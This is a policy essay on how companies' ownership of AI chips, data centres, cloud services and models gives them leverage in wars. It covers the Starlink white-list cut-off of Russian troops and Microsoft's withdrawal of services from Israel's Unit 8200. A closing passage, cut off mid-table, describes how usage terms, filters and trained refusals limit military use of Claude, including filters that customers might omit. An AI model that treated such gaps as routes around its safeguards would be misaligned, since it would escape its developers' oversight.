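# Private control of AI infrastructure and training data, and its influence on peace and security

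## Who owns the computing, models and data, and how ownership becomes influence

Private control of AI infrastructure means that companies, rather than governments, own most of what AI needs to run: specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the cloud services that rent them out, the trained models, the data behind the models, and the networks that carry results to users. Armed forces and governments now rely on this infrastructure in wartime. Mediators, the UN envoys and private peace organisations that help the parties to a conflict negotiate, increasingly rely on it too. They all mostly rent it. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure.

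Ownership of computing, models and data matters for peace and security if it can change any of five things: a state's decision to use force, the course of the fighting, whether a ceasefire comes and holds, what the parties agree in negotiations, and verification, meaning the checks that each side is doing what it promised. A company may greatly affect one of these and have no effect on another. For example, a satellite link that keeps artillery units in contact affects the fighting, but the government may have decided on war long before anyone switched the link on.

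It also helps to separate what a company could do, what it has done, and what effect that had. A company able to cut off an army's access to its services may never do so, or it may do so and the army may find an alternative within a day.

### The AI stack

The AI stack is the set of interdependent layers that make up an AI service: chips, data centres and energy, cloud services, models, data, and connectivity. A supplier is a company that provides one of these layers to a government, a military or a peace organisation. A supplier's home state is the state whose law it mainly has to obey. A chokepoint is a part of the stack that many users depend on and few actors control.

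AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers need thousands of them to train a model, and more to run it for customers. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips. The chips' combined computing capacity is called compute, and analysts usually measure it by the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

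The best public estimates of who owns this compute come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that draws on chipmakers' revenues, company disclosures and analysts' reports. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's total. Google alone owns about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million H100 chips, and leads because of its large stock of chips that it designs itself. All Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent, less than any one of the five. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' combined share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

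These estimates exclude chips smuggled into China despite American export controls, and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch cites an estimate of more than 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024, far fewer than the millions that would close the gap. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts American compute at roughly seven times China's. By Epoch's figures, the five American companies alone own about fourteen times as much as Chinese companies do. The two estimates may count different things, and nobody outside the companies can settle the matter, but both show a very large American lead.

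American companies often build data centres abroad, so a chip's owner and its location can be in different countries. A data centre is subject to local law and depends on the local electricity grid. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, report that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025. That figure is old for this field, since Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But newer counts also show the United States ahead. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch's count of more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, with a combined capacity equal to about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. China has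 three of the top 60. For hyperscale data centres generally, TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest* reports that 15 of the 20 largest markets are in the United States and that Northern Virginia alone has nearly 12 percent of world capacity.

American allies have little AI computing power. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy calculate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less than a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. One reason is money, as America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on building data centres in 2026. The other is how quickly a country can get a data centre powered and running, which matters more in the paper's financial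 model than electricity prices or tax breaks. In that model, a one-year delay costs a medium-sized American facility over $500 million across its life.

Energy is part of this layer because the chips cannot run without it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI compute draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. Governments have started to treat the power supply as a military asset. *Architectures of AI*, by the Australian security researcher Miah Hammond-Errey (2026), cites an American executive order of May 2025 that designated AI data centres "critical defence facilities".

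Cloud companies rent out computing, storage and software over the internet, and they are the part of the AI supply chain that most governments deal with directly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead this market. The best-known AI developers also rent from cloud companies. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. So a ministry that uses Anthropic's model through Amazon's cloud has two suppliers for one service, and either could end it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used under half.

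Competing with the leading developers of models, the trained programs themselves, has become very expensive. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts that company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Our World in Data noted in December 2026 that the seven models with the highest estimates of training compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. However, about half of the notable models in the underlying database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, so the ranking partly reflects which models outsiders could estimate. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. Wang puts the leading American developers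 six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts.

A lead of six to nine months does little to make users dependent on American models. It matters even less when the alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that users already have.

Ownership of data is harder to measure this way. Developers train models on text, images and records. According to Hammond-Errey, Google's parent Alphabet, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple hold most of the consumer data in the West, and Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok are among the other large holders. She doesn't give each company's share, and it is hard to see what a share would mean, because a terabyte of satellite images of a front line is far more valuable to an army than a terabyte of holiday photographs.

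Finally, connectivity consists of undersea cables and satellite networks. Undersea cables carry up to 99 percent of global internet traffic, and over the past decade large technology companies have begun building their own. Hammond-Errey cites Meta's plan for a 50,000-kilometre cable linking the United States, India, South Africa, Brazil and Australia. Satellite networks reach places without working cables, which may include most of the important places in a war.

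### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is a standard economic measure of how concentrated a market is. It squares each company's market share in percent and adds up the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. A market of four companies with 25 percent each scores 2,500, while a market of one company with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each scores 5,200.

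Cloud services are the layer with the best recent data on market share. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier, according to figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

| Supplier | Share (%) | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
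| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Oracle | 4 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | 2 each | 12 |
| Twelve companies at about 1 | 12 together | 12 |
| Total | 90 | 1,358 |

The remaining 10 percent belongs to companies too small to name, which can add only about ten points to the index. The index for cloud services is therefore around 1,360, give or take a few dozen points for rounding. That is well below 1,800, the level above which a market is highly concentrated under the American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines.

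The cloud infrastructure market has become slightly less concentrated. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows that the top three providers' combined share rose from 61 to 63 percent over the two years to late 2025. A year later, their rounded shares again total 61 percent, and their contribution to the concentration index has fallen from 1,410 to 1,293. Most of this decline comes from Amazon. Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025) shows Amazon's share falling from over 32 percent in 2021, and it has since reached 26 percent. However, some of the new competitors depend on the largest providers. Anthropic is listed in the table as a separate supplier, but it rents nearly all its machines from Amazon and Google.

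Measuring concentration by company may be enough for studying prices, but the companies' home countries may matter more for questions of war. A government that fears pressure from Washington gains little by moving from Amazon to Microsoft, since both have to obey US law. When the same market shares are grouped by home country, American companies hold about 79%, Chinese companies 10% and Germany's SAP 1%. The concentration index is then at least 6,340, which is close to a monopoly, whereas the market is only moderately concentrated when measured by company.

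Both numbers describe the world market, but hardly any user can choose from that whole market. In July 2024 the Australian government and Amazon announced a A$2 billion cloud for classified military and intelligence information, which a local Amazon subsidiary will run. Amazon's share of the work that moves onto that system is 100 percent, so it makes little practical difference to the government that other companies also sell cloud services.

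### Are the companies powers in their own right?

Some writers have concluded from this concentration that the companies are now powers in world politics alongside states. In 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman called the emerging order "technopolar". The term adapts the idea of a bipolar or multipolar world, in which the poles are states, to describe a world where technology companies are also poles, with power in areas that states used to keep for themselves.

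Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, think the technopolar claim misdescribes the relationship between companies and states. They expect public and private power to become entangled, with cooperation and conflict at the same time, rather than companies replacing states. They distinguish three forms that power can take. Instrumental power is direct, as when a company lobbies a politician. Structural power comes from a company's position, such as a market share large enough to let it set the agenda without lobbying anyone. Discursive power shapes what people want and regard as normal. Structural and discursive power are harder to observe, so direct cases will always dominate the record, which makes the technopolar claim difficult to prove or disprove.

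Many governments now pursue sovereign AI, an effort to own or control the AI infrastructure and models they rely on. Nvidia promotes its chips as integral to that effort. A state that buys them gains more control over its data centres but also becomes dependent on an American chip designer. Srivastava and Bullock describe states as seeking sovereignty *over* AI and sovereignty *through* AI, and the second usually requires a company's help.

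Hammond-Errey goes further than they do on war. She calls the layers of the stack the "architectures of AI" and argues that the companies dominating them have become national security actors. These companies can affect a state's decision to resort to force in three ways. They can coerce the state, above all by withdrawing a service or threatening to. They can influence it indirectly, through the policy process and the platforms on which the public learns about a conflict. They can also offer it incentives. They might apply pressure while the state is still developing a military capability or during a war, or they might do it by helping the state's opponent. She thinks small and technologically dependent states have the most to lose, and she writes with Australia in mind.

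Her evidence is mostly about services that companies provided or withdrew. At least 18 American technology companies offered services to Ukraine after Russia's invasion of February 2022, often free of charge. They supported communications and reconnaissance, supplied information that helped select targets, and protected infrastructure against cyberattack. She also cites SpaceX's Starlink satellite network in Ukraine and reports that Microsoft cut off accounts belonging to Palestinians abroad and to the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. These cases show that companies make decisions that affect wars, and that no treaty or electorate gave them that role.

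These cases do not establish the claim about going to war. Ukraine did not choose to be invaded, and the companies helped it do what it had already decided to do. The case of the prosecutor's email account concerns an international court, not a state. Hammond-Errey does not document any state whose decision to use force, or to hold back, was changed by a supplier. Her definitions make this omission easy to miss. She counts it as coercion or influence whenever a company provides, removes or threatens to remove a service that somebody relies on. By that definition, every cut-off counts as a success, even if it doesn't change what the user does.

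Her evidence on public opinion has a different weakness, which is that it concerns a government's control of information rather than a private company's. She cites a finding from 2014 that 97 percent of Russians did not believe Russian separatists had shot down flight MH17, the airliner lost over eastern Ukraine, and presents it as an effect of media under heavy state control. The finding is evidence that control of information can shape beliefs about a war. She also acknowledges that the precise effect of social media platforms on public opinion remains difficult to understand.

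The source's closest example of corporate influence on a state's policy comes from the United States. Several technology companies and executives each gave $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and the same companies advocated for the January 2025 order that dismantled earlier AI oversight. This example concerns regulation in the companies' home state and does not show that they influence a foreign government's choice between war and peace.

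The lack of a known case in which a company changed a government's decision to go to war counts against her argument less than it would in a field with good records. She concedes that empirical studies of how governments decide to use force are scarce, and surprisingly so outside the United States. If a supplier had quietly warned a defence minister, the public might not learn of it for decades. But one of the few studies she cites, on nuclear force, gives some reason for doubt, because it concludes that the leader's outlook and personality matter more than institutional structure. A supplier would then have to change the mind of a particular person, who may have reasons for war that a cloud contract would not affect. Companies seem to have the capacity she describes and to have used it on matters short of the decision to fight, but there is no known case yet of their changing that decision.

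### A rule for leverage

What her framework does not supply is a way to tell a strong threat from a weak one. Market share is a poor guide, as the Australian example suggests. Bargaining theory offers something simple that works better: a supplier's leverage is the value of its service to the user minus the value of the best substitute in time. A substitute in time is another way to do the same job that can be working before the crisis is decided. One can write the rule as

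leverage = *V* − *S*,

where *V* is what the service is worth to the user and *S* is what the user could get from the best substitute in time. The difference is the most a user should be willing to give up to keep the service. If the supplier demands more than that, the user does better to refuse and switch.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state faces a border crisis that will be decided in 30 days. Its army coordinates its units through a foreign supplier's cloud service, which is worth 100 points to the army over the 30 days, spread evenly. A second provider could do the job 80 percent as well, but the army has neither service while it switches. If switching takes 15 days, the substitute works for half of the crisis and is worth half of 80, or 40 points. The first supplier's leverage is the difference, 60 points.

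| Days needed to switch (invented) | Value of the substitute | Supplier's leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 0 | 100 |
| 15 | 40 | 60 |
| 6 | 64 | 36 |
| 3 | 72 | 28 |
| 0 | 80 | 20 |

The supplier has the same product, market share and contract in every row. Only the time the army needs to switch suppliers changes, and as it shortens, the supplier's leverage falls from 100 to 20. If the supplier demands that the army call off an operation that the army values at 50 points, the army should give in if switching would take 15 days but not if it would take three. The break-even point is a little over 11 days.

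The length of the crisis matters as much as the time needed to switch. If the same 100 points were spread over 150 days, an army that needed 15 days to switch would face leverage of only 28, the same as an army that needs three days in a 30-day crisis. A cut-off that would be ruinous in the first week of an invasion may do little harm in the third year of a war of attrition.

The rule also ranks the layers of the stack differently from the ownership figures. Chips are the most concentrated layer by country, but chips that a state has already bought keep working if the maker stops selling to it, so a refusal affects the state only when it wants to expand or replace what it has. A cloud supplier can end its service at once. The supplier of a model reached over the internet can do the same, but the user may have a tolerable replacement the same day if it has kept an open-weight model ready on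 its own machines. An open-weight model hosted by the cloud company that has just cut the user off would not help.

Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so a state that loses its supplier may also have to wait to buy replacement capacity. Building capacity takes even longer. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy expect the gigawatt-scale projects that Australia and France have planned to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier. Such projects could reduce a supplier's leverage in a future crisis, but they would not be ready for one that starts next month.

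The rule gives the most a supplier can extract, and most suppliers will get less. Cutting off a customer costs the supplier revenue and frightens its other customers, and the customer may be able to fine it, sue it or seize its local data centres. A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the supplier more than the customer. The customer also has to know *V* and *S*. A defence ministry that has never tried to run its systems without the supplier can only guess at both, so it may misjudge whether to concede to a threat or defy it.

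## Cutting off a service during a war

A supplier that wants to cut off a user in a war zone must first identify the user by account, device, location or pattern of use. It also needs grounds to act, usually a breach of its terms or a government request. It then disables, for example, an account, a store of data or a batch of satellite terminals, and the user looks for a workaround.

Cutting off a service can go wrong if the supplier can't tell its users apart, if it disconnects friends along with enemies, or if a user has enough warning to leave first. Two recent cut-offs had very different results. In February 2026 SpaceX disconnected Russian troops in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet network, and disrupted their communications almost at once. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud and AI services that an Israeli intelligence unit was using, but the unit had apparently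 moved its data out weeks earlier.

### Starlink before 2026

A Starlink terminal is a small portable dish that connects to satellites in low orbit. Ukraine has about 200,000 of them, according to The Insider's *No connection*, and they are the army's main tool for communication and command. Drone crews send live video over Starlink, which lets soldiers correct artillery fire and steer attack drones onto their targets.

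Early in the war, Ukraine's access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, depended heavily on the judgement of Elon Musk, who runs the company. Sources told Reuters that in autumn 2022 he ordered a shutdown during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Kherson region, and that he feared too much Ukrainian success would bring a Russian nuclear response. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The Insider attributes the same fear to him in a second episode, when Ukrainian naval drones heading for Russia's fleet near Crimea had no connection. Musk says that Starlink had never covered those waters and that he turned down a request to switch it on. Refusing to extend a service is a lesser act than withdrawing one, but either would have left the drones without a connection.

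In June 2023 the US Defense Department confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine under a contract with SpaceX. It did not publish the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how far the contract limits Musk's discretion. Only a few thousand terminals in Ukraine use Starshield, the military version of the network, and the army's other terminals are ordinary commercial ones.

Russian troops also used Starlink. They bought terminals through unofficial importers and activated the accounts in the names of front people in third countries. Evidence of this emerged as early as 2024. For more than a year they used the terminals mostly on the ground, but in late 2025 they began mounting them on drones.

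The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes how Starlink extended the range of Russian drones. The Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of 30 kilometres. With Starlink, operators could steer it in real time against trucks on a highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front, and Ukrainian jamming had little effect. The range of a larger drone, the BM-35, reportedly rose from 200 kilometres to as much as 500.

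A drone strike on a passenger train in the Kharkiv region on 27 January 2026, which killed at least five people, prompted Ukraine to act and led to the cut-off. The Insider reports that the operators controlled the drone through Starlink. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister and a well-known specialist in military radio, thought they had probably used a mesh network, in which drones relay the signal to one another, but said it was possibly Starlink.

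### The white list

SpaceX could not easily tell which army was using a Starlink terminal. Russian and Ukrainian positions are often intermingled along the front, so a terminal's location did not reliably identify its user. Sales records were not much better, because only about half of the terminals in Ukraine had come through official channels.

Ukraine's defence ministry contacted SpaceX within hours of the first reports of Russian drones using Starlink over Ukrainian cities, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine is Securing Starlink Access*, a government account. As the quickest fix, SpaceX set terminals in Ukraine to disconnect when they moved faster than about 75 to 90 kilometres an hour, the range given in The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*. The BM-35 drone flies at 150 to 200 kilometres an hour, too fast to stay connected.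 The limit did not affect stationary terminals in dugouts, so Russian command posts kept their connection.

The white list made it possible to cut off Russian terminals without finding them. Ukraine listed its own terminals, and SpaceX disconnected every other one in the country. According to *Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, users registered by supplying the kit number from the box, the terminal's identification number and the Starlink account number, or as many of these as they had. Soldiers sent the details through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, while businesses used a government website and civilians went to public service centres.

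SpaceX could not have done this without the ministry, because only the ministry could identify the terminals on Ukraine's side. The method also put Ukraine's own troops at risk, since any unit that failed to register would lose its connection too. Some units did lose their connection, and they could not get back online immediately because the ministry updated the list only once a day. Beskrestnov said the great majority had registered in time and that Ukrainian forces had no serious problems, according to *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, an analysis by the Polish state research institute OSW. The risk may help explain why nobody had tried a white list in 2024, when Russia was already known to be using Starlink but was not yet using it to fly drones over Kyiv.

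Accounts of the cut-off give different dates because they refer to different measures. The Institute for the Study of War dates the block to 1 February, which is about right for drones, since the speed limit was working by 31 January or 1 February. OSW dates it to 5 February, which is about right for troops on the ground. Ukraine's cabinet adopted the white list on 2 February, and Russian troops reported mass failures of their terminals on 5 February.

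### What Russian forces lost

Russian complaints are the best evidence that the block hurt Russia's forces, because they came from supporters of the war, who had no reason to exaggerate Ukraine's success. Alexander Sladkov, a Russian war correspondent, wrote that control of the fighting in some sectors had fallen back to its 2022 level. Another reported that most command posts had no video feeds. A deputy defence minister insisted that the block "did not affect the intensity and effectiveness" of Russia's drone troops, but pro-war bloggers ridiculed the official denials.

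Ukrainian sources made stronger claims. Beskrestnov called the cutoff a disaster for the Russians and said assaults had stopped in many areas. A partisan group claimed that twelve Russian soldiers died when units that had lost contact fired on each other, but The War Zone could not verify this.

The statistics on assaults are weaker evidence than they look. Ukraine's general staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February, a fall of at least 41 percent. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually violent and the following week was close to normal. Three of the quieter days came before SpaceX disconnected the ground terminals on 5 February.

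The effect on long-range drones is clearer. Rubikon, a Russian drone organisation that publishes videos of its attacks, showed strikes on dozens of targets along one Ukrainian highway on 30 January. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Rubikon stopped giving the locations of its strikes from 4 February, and The Insider found no new videos of attacks deep behind the front. These omissions are only indirect evidence, but Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that the Molniya drones that had been hitting supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region had disappeared.

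Russian forces replaced some of Starlink's functions within days and others hardly at all. By 9 February, four days after the mass disconnection, Beskrestnov was reporting large deliveries of terminals for Yamal and Express, two Russian satellite systems. Yet the commander of a Ukrainian drone brigade expected Russia to need about six months to find an alternative to Starlink. These accounts can both be right because they concern different functions.

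| Job Starlink had done | What Russian units turned to | Weakness of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and text | Radios, field telephones, Yamal dishes | Short range without repeaters; large dishes can give away command posts |
| Live video to command posts | Fibre-optic cable, chains of radio links | Slow to install and conceal; Ukrainian drones attack the antennas |
| Steering drones far behind the front | Mesh networks | Needs many drones in the air at once; not every type carries the equipment |

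Yamal's satellites are in a much higher orbit than Starlink's, so their signal takes longer to arrive. Russian soldiers complained that wind or snow moved the dish off its beam and that the connection was barely good enough to send a message.

Others tried to get back onto Starlink. They paid Ukrainians to register terminals in their own names, and Ukrainian officials said that people in Russia were blackmailing prisoners' families into doing the same. One Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. A Ukrainian hacker group responded by setting up fake registration services, which collected almost $6,000 from Russian soldiers and the locations of nearly 2,500 terminals. By those figures, the workaround may have exposed more terminals than it reconnected.

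Russia kept attacking Ukrainian supply lines despite this. A spokesman for Ukraine's southern forces said on 17 February that Russian troops in the Zaporizhzhia sector were launching fewer small attack drones and more glide bombs, which need no link to an operator.

### How much ground the cut-off won

On 8 and 9 February Ukrainian forces attacked in the east of the Zaporizhzhia region. The Insider calls this their most successful offensive since the summer of 2023, and calculates from the Institute for the Study of War's data that they retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week. A more conservative estimate is 49 square kilometres. The dispute is partly about whether Russia had held all of this land. DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front, said that Russia had never captured some of the places and that they had been in a grey zone. Even 200 square kilometres is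 well under 1 percent of the land Russia occupies.

NATO officials attributed the success directly to the Starlink block, and independent analysts agreed. The timing fits this explanation, and the mechanism is plausible because troops without live video will be slower to notice an attack and direct fire against it.

But SpaceX disconnected Russian troops along the whole front, and Ukraine advanced in only one part of it. During the same week, Russian forces captured Shakhove after months of fighting, gained ground southeast of Sloviansk and took back some neighbourhoods in Kupiansk. The disconnection alone therefore cannot explain the advance in the south. Ukraine had also moved large forces there, which is the other cause The Insider mentions. Armies do not usually assemble such forces in three days, so Ukraine had probably begun preparing before 5 February. It may have timed the attack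 to follow a disconnection that its own ministry was arranging.

The block most likely helped Ukraine attack faster and with fewer losses where it already had the troops to do so. There is no good basis for estimating what percentage of the ground Ukraine gained was due to the block. The case that it interrupted Russia's long-range drone strikes is much stronger, because the interruption followed directly from losing the link and Russia had no comparable replacement.

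There is no sign that the cutoff affected the negotiations. On 5 February, delegations from Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed to exchange 157 prisoners from each side, the first exchange in five months.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to discuss moving large amounts of sensitive intelligence to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The unit had concluded that its own servers could not store the phone calls of an entire population. From 2022 it used Azure to store recordings of millions of calls a day by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit intended to store.

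The public learned of this on 6 August 2025 from an investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources inside the company and Israeli military intelligence, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Some intelligence sources said officers had used the stored calls to prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

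Microsoft (2025) announced in May 2025 that a first review of its work for the Israeli military had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud and AI technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the defence ministry had broken its terms. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines. After the August reports, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

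In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's reporting and had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He did not name the unit.

Microsoft treats the customer's files as private, so the reviewers did not open them and used the company's own business records, such as financial statements and internal emails. A storage bill can show that a customer keeps a great deal of data in the Netherlands, but not whose phone calls the data contains. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. The company needed the leak to learn that it might have a problem, and even then could confirm only part of the story.

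Identification was also difficult inside the company. In spring 2026 a team from headquarters went to Israel to examine whether the local branch had been open about how the defence ministry used the company's systems. The inquiry also covered other military units. The branch's general manager and several other managers left in May, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

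### Did the cut-off stop anything?

Before Microsoft acted, the unit seems to have moved the main collection of recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes held in a Dutch data centre, out of the country within days of the August investigation. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. These details come from the Guardian's follow-up, reproduced in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian, so it remains unconfirmed that Amazon received the data.

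The reported speed is plausible. Moving 8,000 terabytes in ten days would take a steady connection of about 74 gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a large data centre. The unit also had more than ten days, since fifty days passed between the first article and Microsoft's announcement.

An Israeli security official, speaking anonymously, said that the decision caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025). The official had an obvious reason to play down the harm, but the claim is consistent with the reported move, and other officials told Israeli media that the unit had expected the block and backed up its data.

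Some evidence suggests that the cutoff did weaken the unit's capabilities. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the unit had lost Microsoft's large-scale data processing, including AI tools for analysis, and that the military's existing servers could not handle data at the same scale. Moving recordings does not automatically move the software that transcribes, translates and searches them. Analysts may have had a worse system for weeks or months while engineers rebuilt those tools elsewhere, but the public would have no way of knowing.

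Microsoft had also disabled only part of what the Israeli military used. The military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties later alleged that Azure still hosted critical parts of Al Minasseq, which the council described as central to Israel's control of Palestinians' movement, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*.

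Smith's stated aim was to stop Microsoft's services from supporting mass surveillance of civilians, and the cut-off achieved this for the services it disabled. But there is no evidence that Palestinians were surveilled less afterwards.

Microsoft closed the review in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reported that the factual findings had not changed and that the company had given the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms. Microsoft promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts, closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, and a channel for staff to report concerns anonymously. None of these measures would let Microsoft inspect a customer's data, so it will probably still rely on employees and journalists to discover the next case.

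### Warning time

SpaceX asked nothing of the Russian army and Microsoft was enforcing its terms of service, so neither company was bargaining. The leverage rule still applies, because the damage a user suffers from a cut-off is also the most it should give up to avoid one.

The two cases show that the rule should also account for warning, the time between the first sign of trouble and the cut-off. A user can spend that time preparing a substitute, so the period without service is roughly the time needed to switch minus the warning. If the warning is longer than the time needed to switch, the user need not lose any service.

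The Russian army had about four days between the announcement of the white list and the mass disconnection. It needed about six months to replace the service for drone control far behind the front, which left a gap of nearly six months. For basic text messages, the gap lasted only days. Unit 8200 had fifty days and apparently needed far fewer to move its recordings, so it had no gap in storage. The length of any gap in its analysis is unknown.

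The difference came from how each cutoff was carried out and whether the user had alternatives, and had little to do with how determined either supplier was. Ukraine wanted to surprise an enemy, while Microsoft was dealing with a customer, and it investigated before acting and told the ministry its decision. This procedure is fairer to the customer and reduces the risk of cutting off a lawful user by mistake, but it also gives a user who has broken the rules time to leave. Unit 8200 also had alternatives, since several companies sell storage on the scale it needed, while no other satellite network could do what Starlink did for a cheap drone.

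A cut-off also changes what the user buys next. According to Globes, Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google by May 2026, leaving Microsoft to supply mainly simpler products such as office software. Microsoft therefore has much less leverage over this customer than before. Amazon and Google may have given up their own leverage, because their contracts with the Israeli government reportedly make it hard for them to cancel on their own initiative.

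Berger (2025) warns in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that if such cut-offs become common, security agencies may avoid relying on private companies, especially foreign ones. So far, Israel's defence ministry has taken the easier step of moving to private American companies that had accepted stricter terms, which a smaller customer might not get.

### The threats nobody hears about

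Suppliers' threats may work more often than these cases suggest. When a threat succeeds, the customer gives way, the service continues, and neither side has much reason to tell anyone.

The number of public cut-offs doesn't show how often private threats to cut off a service succeed. In a hypothetical case, suppliers privately threaten 100 governments. If 70 give in and the suppliers carry out the threat against only ten of the 30 that refuse, the public sees ten cut-offs, all of them cases in which the threat failed. If only five give in and the suppliers again carry out ten threats, the public sees the same ten cut-offs, although the success rate has fallen from 70 percent to 5 percent.

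The known cases also probably understate how much harm a cut-off can do. Governments with no substitute for a service have the strongest reason to give in to the provider's demands, so those that refuse and lose the service will tend to be the ones that can manage without it. Unit 8200 looks like such a user. The Russian army does not, and it is among the known cases only because it lost service without being offered a chance to comply.

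The record is also skewed towards cases that became public. Ukraine had to announce the white list so that its own soldiers would register, and Microsoft acted after a leak, under pressure from employees and investors. A private conversation between a cloud company and a defence ministry would leave no such trace. There may be very few of these conversations, but their number is unknown. The Israeli defence ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026. If the ministry accepts new limits to keep its office software, the public may never find out.

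## Conditions on what a military may do with a model

Microsoft enforced its terms against Unit 8200 after the fact, and only because journalists told it where to look. A supplier can also try to limit in advance what a military does with a model. It can write usage terms, which are the contract clauses and policies that set out what a customer may do with a service. It can run filters, which are separate programs that block forbidden requests and answers. It can also train the model to refuse forbidden requests.

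A contract clause works only if the customer complies or the supplier can detect a violation. A filter works only while it is running, and a customer that hosts the model may be able to leave it out. Refusals trained into a model come with it wherever it runs and don't require the supplier to monitor its use.

### Clauses, filters and training in Claude

Much of what the public knows about these limits on military systems comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, brought against the US Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises the undisputed evidence on both the commercial version of Claude and Claude Gov, a version for national security users.

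| Limit | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | Anthropic's full usage policy | Fewer restrictions: the terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
| Filters | Detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot block anything |
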